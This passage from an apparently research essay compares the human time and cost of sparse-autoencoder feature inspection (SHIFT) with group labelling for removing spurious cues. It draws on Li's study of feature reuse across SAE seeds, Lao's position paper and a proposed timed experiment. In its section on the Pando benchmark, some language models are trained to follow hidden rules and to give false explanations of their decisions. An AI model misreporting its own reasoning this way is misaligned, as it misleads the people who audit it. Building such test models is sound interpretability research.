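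The fourth row most closely matches how Marks and colleagues ran SHIFT, because researchers did the judging. At a 1% share, labelling takes about eight times as long as inspection, so labelling is cheaper only if a judge earns more than about eight times as much as a labeller.

Using five judges for each feature but only one for each label is hard to justify unless features are much harder to judge. They probably are, but the number of judges should be based on measured disagreement on each task rather than habit.

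When the spurious cue is already recorded, as the hospital is in Camelyon17, t is zero and labelling groups takes less human supervision than inspecting features at any minority share above zero.

Monetary estimates are also less certain than they look. In one study that Sporring reviews, researchers timed an expert correcting a model's outlines of tumours and estimated a saving of $5.63 per examination, with a 95% interval from a loss of $7.26 to a saving of $26.09.

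### Using a judgment again

If several repairs could share the same feature judgments, those judgments would be counted only once, and inspection would require much less human supervision per repair. Whether repairs can share them depends on the task and the SAE.

A judgment that a feature is irrelevant applies to one task. In the ImageNet study, Moayeri and colleagues found that 63.8% of the spurious features were part of the object for some other class. A team could reuse its list of gender features for another classifier that should ignore gender, but it would still have to judge any feature that only the new classifier uses.

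Retraining the SAE causes a different problem, because two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested how often ablating a feature in one SAE has the same effect as ablating its counterpart in another. Li trained five SAEs for each of three settings, using the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP, and paired the features of any two SAEs so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall. For each of 2,560 pairs per setting, Li then computed

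ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where δ is the change in the model's output on an image after ablating the first feature, δ′ is the change after ablating its counterpart, and the sums run over the same held-out images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the two changes differ by no more than half the size of the first.

| Setting | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
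|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many SAE features | 70% | 57% |

None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when Li replaced the second SAE with one whose directions stayed random, and none passed when Li shuffled the pairing among trained features. The matches are therefore real, but many features have no usable counterpart. Combining several features of the second SAE hardly helped.

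If the same shares held for SHIFT, between 8 and 47 of the 67 judgments would still apply after the SAE was retrained, and a person would need 15 to 44 minutes to judge the rest. These ranges are only a guide, because Li studied vision models and sampled features at random, whereas SHIFT uses a language model and the features that matter most to a classifier.

Deciding which judgments to keep needs almost no human time. Li found that a cheaper comparison, made at the layer where the SAE sits, predicts the outcome for all but 1.3% of pairs or fewer:

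layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two features' directions, ρ is the cosine between their activities across the images, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The pair should pass if the error is at most 0.25. With c = 0.95, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1, the error is 0.29, so two features that point in almost the same direction can still fail because they are active in different places.

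Passing means that the ablation has the same effect, not necessarily that the feature has the same meaning. Li tried to test meaning by naming features after the objects they respond to, but more than nine in ten got no name. Among the named pairs, the names matched in all that passed and in 29 of the 30 that failed. A person's judgment of a feature might therefore remain correct even when ablating it no longer has the same effect.

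A team can avoid the problem by keeping its old SAE as long as the underlying model stays the same. Li did not test what happens when the model changes, which is the more common reason to train a new SAE.

### The same ten labels for every tool

None of the seven cases gave inspection and labelling the same budget. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for a neighbouring problem, holds the number of labels fixed. It uses 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, trained to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each rule is a small decision tree over one to four of ten stated fields, such as whether logging is on or how risky a request is. A language model acting as investigator sees ten of the trained model's decisions and writes down its guess at the rule. A second language model then applies that guess to 90 further cases.

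Every version of the investigator gets the same ten decisions. One gets nothing else, and the others also get the output of a single tool run on those ten cases. Zhong and colleagues also varied what the trained model would reveal if asked. They trained some models to give no explanation of their decisions, some to give the true rule, and some to give a false one. These are the accuracies on the further cases, with 90% intervals of about two points either way:

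| Information beyond the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| None, but assumes a decision tree | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

SAE features were no better than the ten decisions alone. Gradients, which measure how sensitive a decision is to each field, added about three points, and a refined version called relevance patching added four to six. Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what the scores depend on. Whether a field was part of the hidden rule explained a further 55.5% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but only 0.1% of the variation in SAE scores.

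The last row is a search program rather than a language model. It finds decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and takes a majority vote among them. It doesn't use the model's internals, but it is given the form of the answer, which helped about as much as gradients did. Similarly, a list of gendered words helped about as much as SHIFT.

The lead also depended on the budget. When the investigator saw three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching led by about ten points if the models gave no explanation or a false one, and the gap narrowed with more decisions. A comparison at a single budget can therefore make the same tool look very useful or barely useful, depending on the budget chosen.

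Pando measures how well an investigator predicts a model, not how well anyone repairs it. The public SAEs may also lack features for rules that the models learned later. A more basic limit here is that Pando equalises labels but not the amount of reading. An investigator with SAE output has more text to read, which hardly matters for a language model but is most of the effort for a person.

### Inputs without an obvious price

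Writing down "the cue is gender" takes a second, so the formula assigns it almost no cost. One alternative is to charge what it would cost to discover the cue. Moayeri and colleagues' crowdworkers found spurious features at $4.10 each, which would be a fair charge for one cue on a similar list. Another is to run the repair with and without knowledge of the cue and report the difference. Pando makes this comparison for a model's explanation of itself. Investigators who could use the true explanation scored 8.8 points higher than those with the ten decisions alone, and a false explanation lowered scores by about two points. A wrong suspicion about a cue could also do harm, and testing a repair only with the correct cue would not reveal that risk.

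Failed attempts usually go unrecorded. SHIFT's 67 judgments exclude the time Marks and colleagues spent reading neurons before they gave up on them. Zhong and colleagues kept a better log. Their AI research agent spent about 25.5 hours and $600 trying 78 versions of the investigator. It discarded more than 45 of them, and the best one beat relevance patching by one or two points, mostly within the margin of error. Counting only the best version would put the cost at about $8 instead of $600.

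Who should pay the other $592 depends on whether the result can be reused. If later users can adopt the winning version unchanged, the search is a one-off cost and R is large. If every new dataset needs its own search, each repair incurs the full cost. Researchers who publish a new method tend to treat their search as a one-off cost, but developers often find that they have to repeat it.

The supervision in a judgment is hardest to measure when the judge has already seen the test results. A judge who changes her mind about five features because the model still does badly on one group spends only a few minutes, but nobody can say how much the test labels guided her. The only way to avoid this problem completely is to finalize the judgments before anyone opens the test set. Where that is impossible, authors can at least mark later additions, as Li does with a dagger beside every analysis added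 after the planned comparisons were scored.

### Undeclared supervision, and whether counting it is practical

The same accounting problem affects methods that use no labels. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that learning from unlabelled images still involves human supervision, because people decided which images to take, keep and alter. A photographer who centres the subject gives a model information about what counts as an object. A web search for "cup" returns mostly pictures with the handle on the right. Training methods also add assumptions. Many train a model to treat an image and its mirror image as the same thing, which is sensible for cats but harmful for road signs.

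Lao found that researchers increasingly rely on such inherited choices. Lao checked 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title from CVPR, a large computer vision conference, and the share that depended on somebody else's pretrained model rose steadily from 2020 to 2025. Lao proposes a short checklist in which authors would state which pretrained models they used and whether they changed them, where the data came from and how people filtered it, which alterations the training ignores, and whether anyone tuned settings on the evaluation data.

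Most of the repairs in the opening table used human contributions that would need to be reported. Much of DFR's result on Waterbirds depends on the people who labelled ImageNet, and SHIFT's judges relied on the people whose writing is in The Pile.

One objection is that every system rests on human choices, so if all of them count as supervision, the word no longer distinguishes between systems. Lao agrees that assumptions are unavoidable but answers that this makes stating them more important. Lao also considers the worry that attention to assumptions will split the field and complicate evaluation, and expects the opposite, because authors could then compare methods on their intended terms.

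Trying to count every human input is too optimistic if counting means putting a figure on the labour. Nobody could say how much of the labour behind ImageNet should count towards a bird classifier pretrained on it, and a reviewer could always name another uncounted input. If each method had its own list of assumptions, two methods might never be comparable.

But a comparison depends only on the inputs that differ. When DFR and an SAE method repair the same pretrained network, both use the ImageNet labels, so those labels cancel, whatever their value. The SAE and the 1,199 group labels do not cancel. When one method uses a pretrained network and the other starts from scratch, the simplest solution is to rerun one of them to remove the difference. Authors can then declare every input, as Lao proposes, and assign values only to the few that differ. The objection still applies to rankings that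 combine scores from many papers, because almost nothing cancels in them.

### A timed test

The test proposed here does not come from any of the works above. It would compare inspection with labelling and with the direct use of knowledge, allowing the same amount of human time for each.

The task should have a cue that deleting a few words does not remove. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* mentions earlier studies that tried to separate the sentiment of product reviews from the product's category. A classifier could learn sentiment from positive reviews of books and negative reviews of kitchen goods. The researchers would build three training sets, with minority groups making up 10%, 1% and 0% of each class.

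People would work in six groups, and nobody would join more than one, because anyone who has seen the cue cannot unlearn it:

| Method | Told only the task | Also told the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Judge whether each feature is relevant to sentiment | Judge whether each feature relates to the product |
| Labelling | Search the examples for a likely cue, then label it | Label the product category |
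| Direct use of knowledge | List words that express sentiment | List words to delete or swap |

SHIFT has not been tested under the conditions in the left-hand column. Judges there would be told what the classifier is for and that it should ignore everything else, but not what it has wrongly learned. The bottom row serves the same purpose as word deletion did for SHIFT, and its left-hand cell resembles concept bottleneck probing.

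Timing should start when a person begins reading the instructions and include time spent on features they decide to keep, examples that turn out to belong to the majority, and unsuccessful searches. Each person would work for an hour, and the software would save their work after 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60 minutes. At 45 seconds per feature, an inspector would judge about 80 features. At five seconds per review, a labeller would label 720 reviews. If two minority groups together make up 10% of the reviews, the labeller would find about 36 examples from each group, or three or four if they make up 1%.

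A fixed program would turn each saved state into a repaired classifier, so nobody could adjust a repair by hand. Every method would use the same validation data for tuning, with minority examples in the same proportion as in the training set. Every method could also retrain the last layer, since that step helped SHIFT so much on Gemma. The researchers would open the test set once, after the last person had finished.

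The inspection groups also need a control for the judging. For each judge, a program would ablate a few hundred random sets of features from the list the judge saw, each the same size as the set the judge selected, and then ablate the whole list. This takes no human time and, unlike the random control for SHIFT, would separate the value of the judgments from the value of the ranking.

The result would be a graph for each training set, plotting worst-group accuracy against minutes spent, with a line for each group of people. With a graph, nobody has to choose a budget in advance, a choice that mattered in Pando, and a developer could read off the results at whatever budget applies. Wages can be included afterwards by rescaling the minutes for one line. If inspectors cost six times as much per hour as labellers, ten minutes of inspection should be compared with an hour of labelling.

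The people who inspect features or label groups should not have invented any of the methods being compared. Sporring describes a study that compared two ways of annotating images, allowing the same amount of time for each. The two annotators were also co-authors, and they always used the same method first. That method did slightly better, but the difference was not significant, and the design could not separate the effect of the method from the effects of practice or tiredness.

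With ten people in each group, one hour each and a single training set, the test would take 60 hours. Using all three training sets would take 180 hours, which is less than the 240 hours that Moayeri and colleagues' crowdworkers spent on neurons, and would cost $9,000 at $50 an hour. If results from people using the same method had a standard deviation of five points, the average of ten would have a standard error of 1.6 points, and the test could detect a gap between two methods of about 4.5 points. A gap as large as SHIFT's 21-point lead over concept bottleneck probing on Pythia would be easy to detect, while a gap like its six-point lead on Gemma would be near the limit of what the test could detect.
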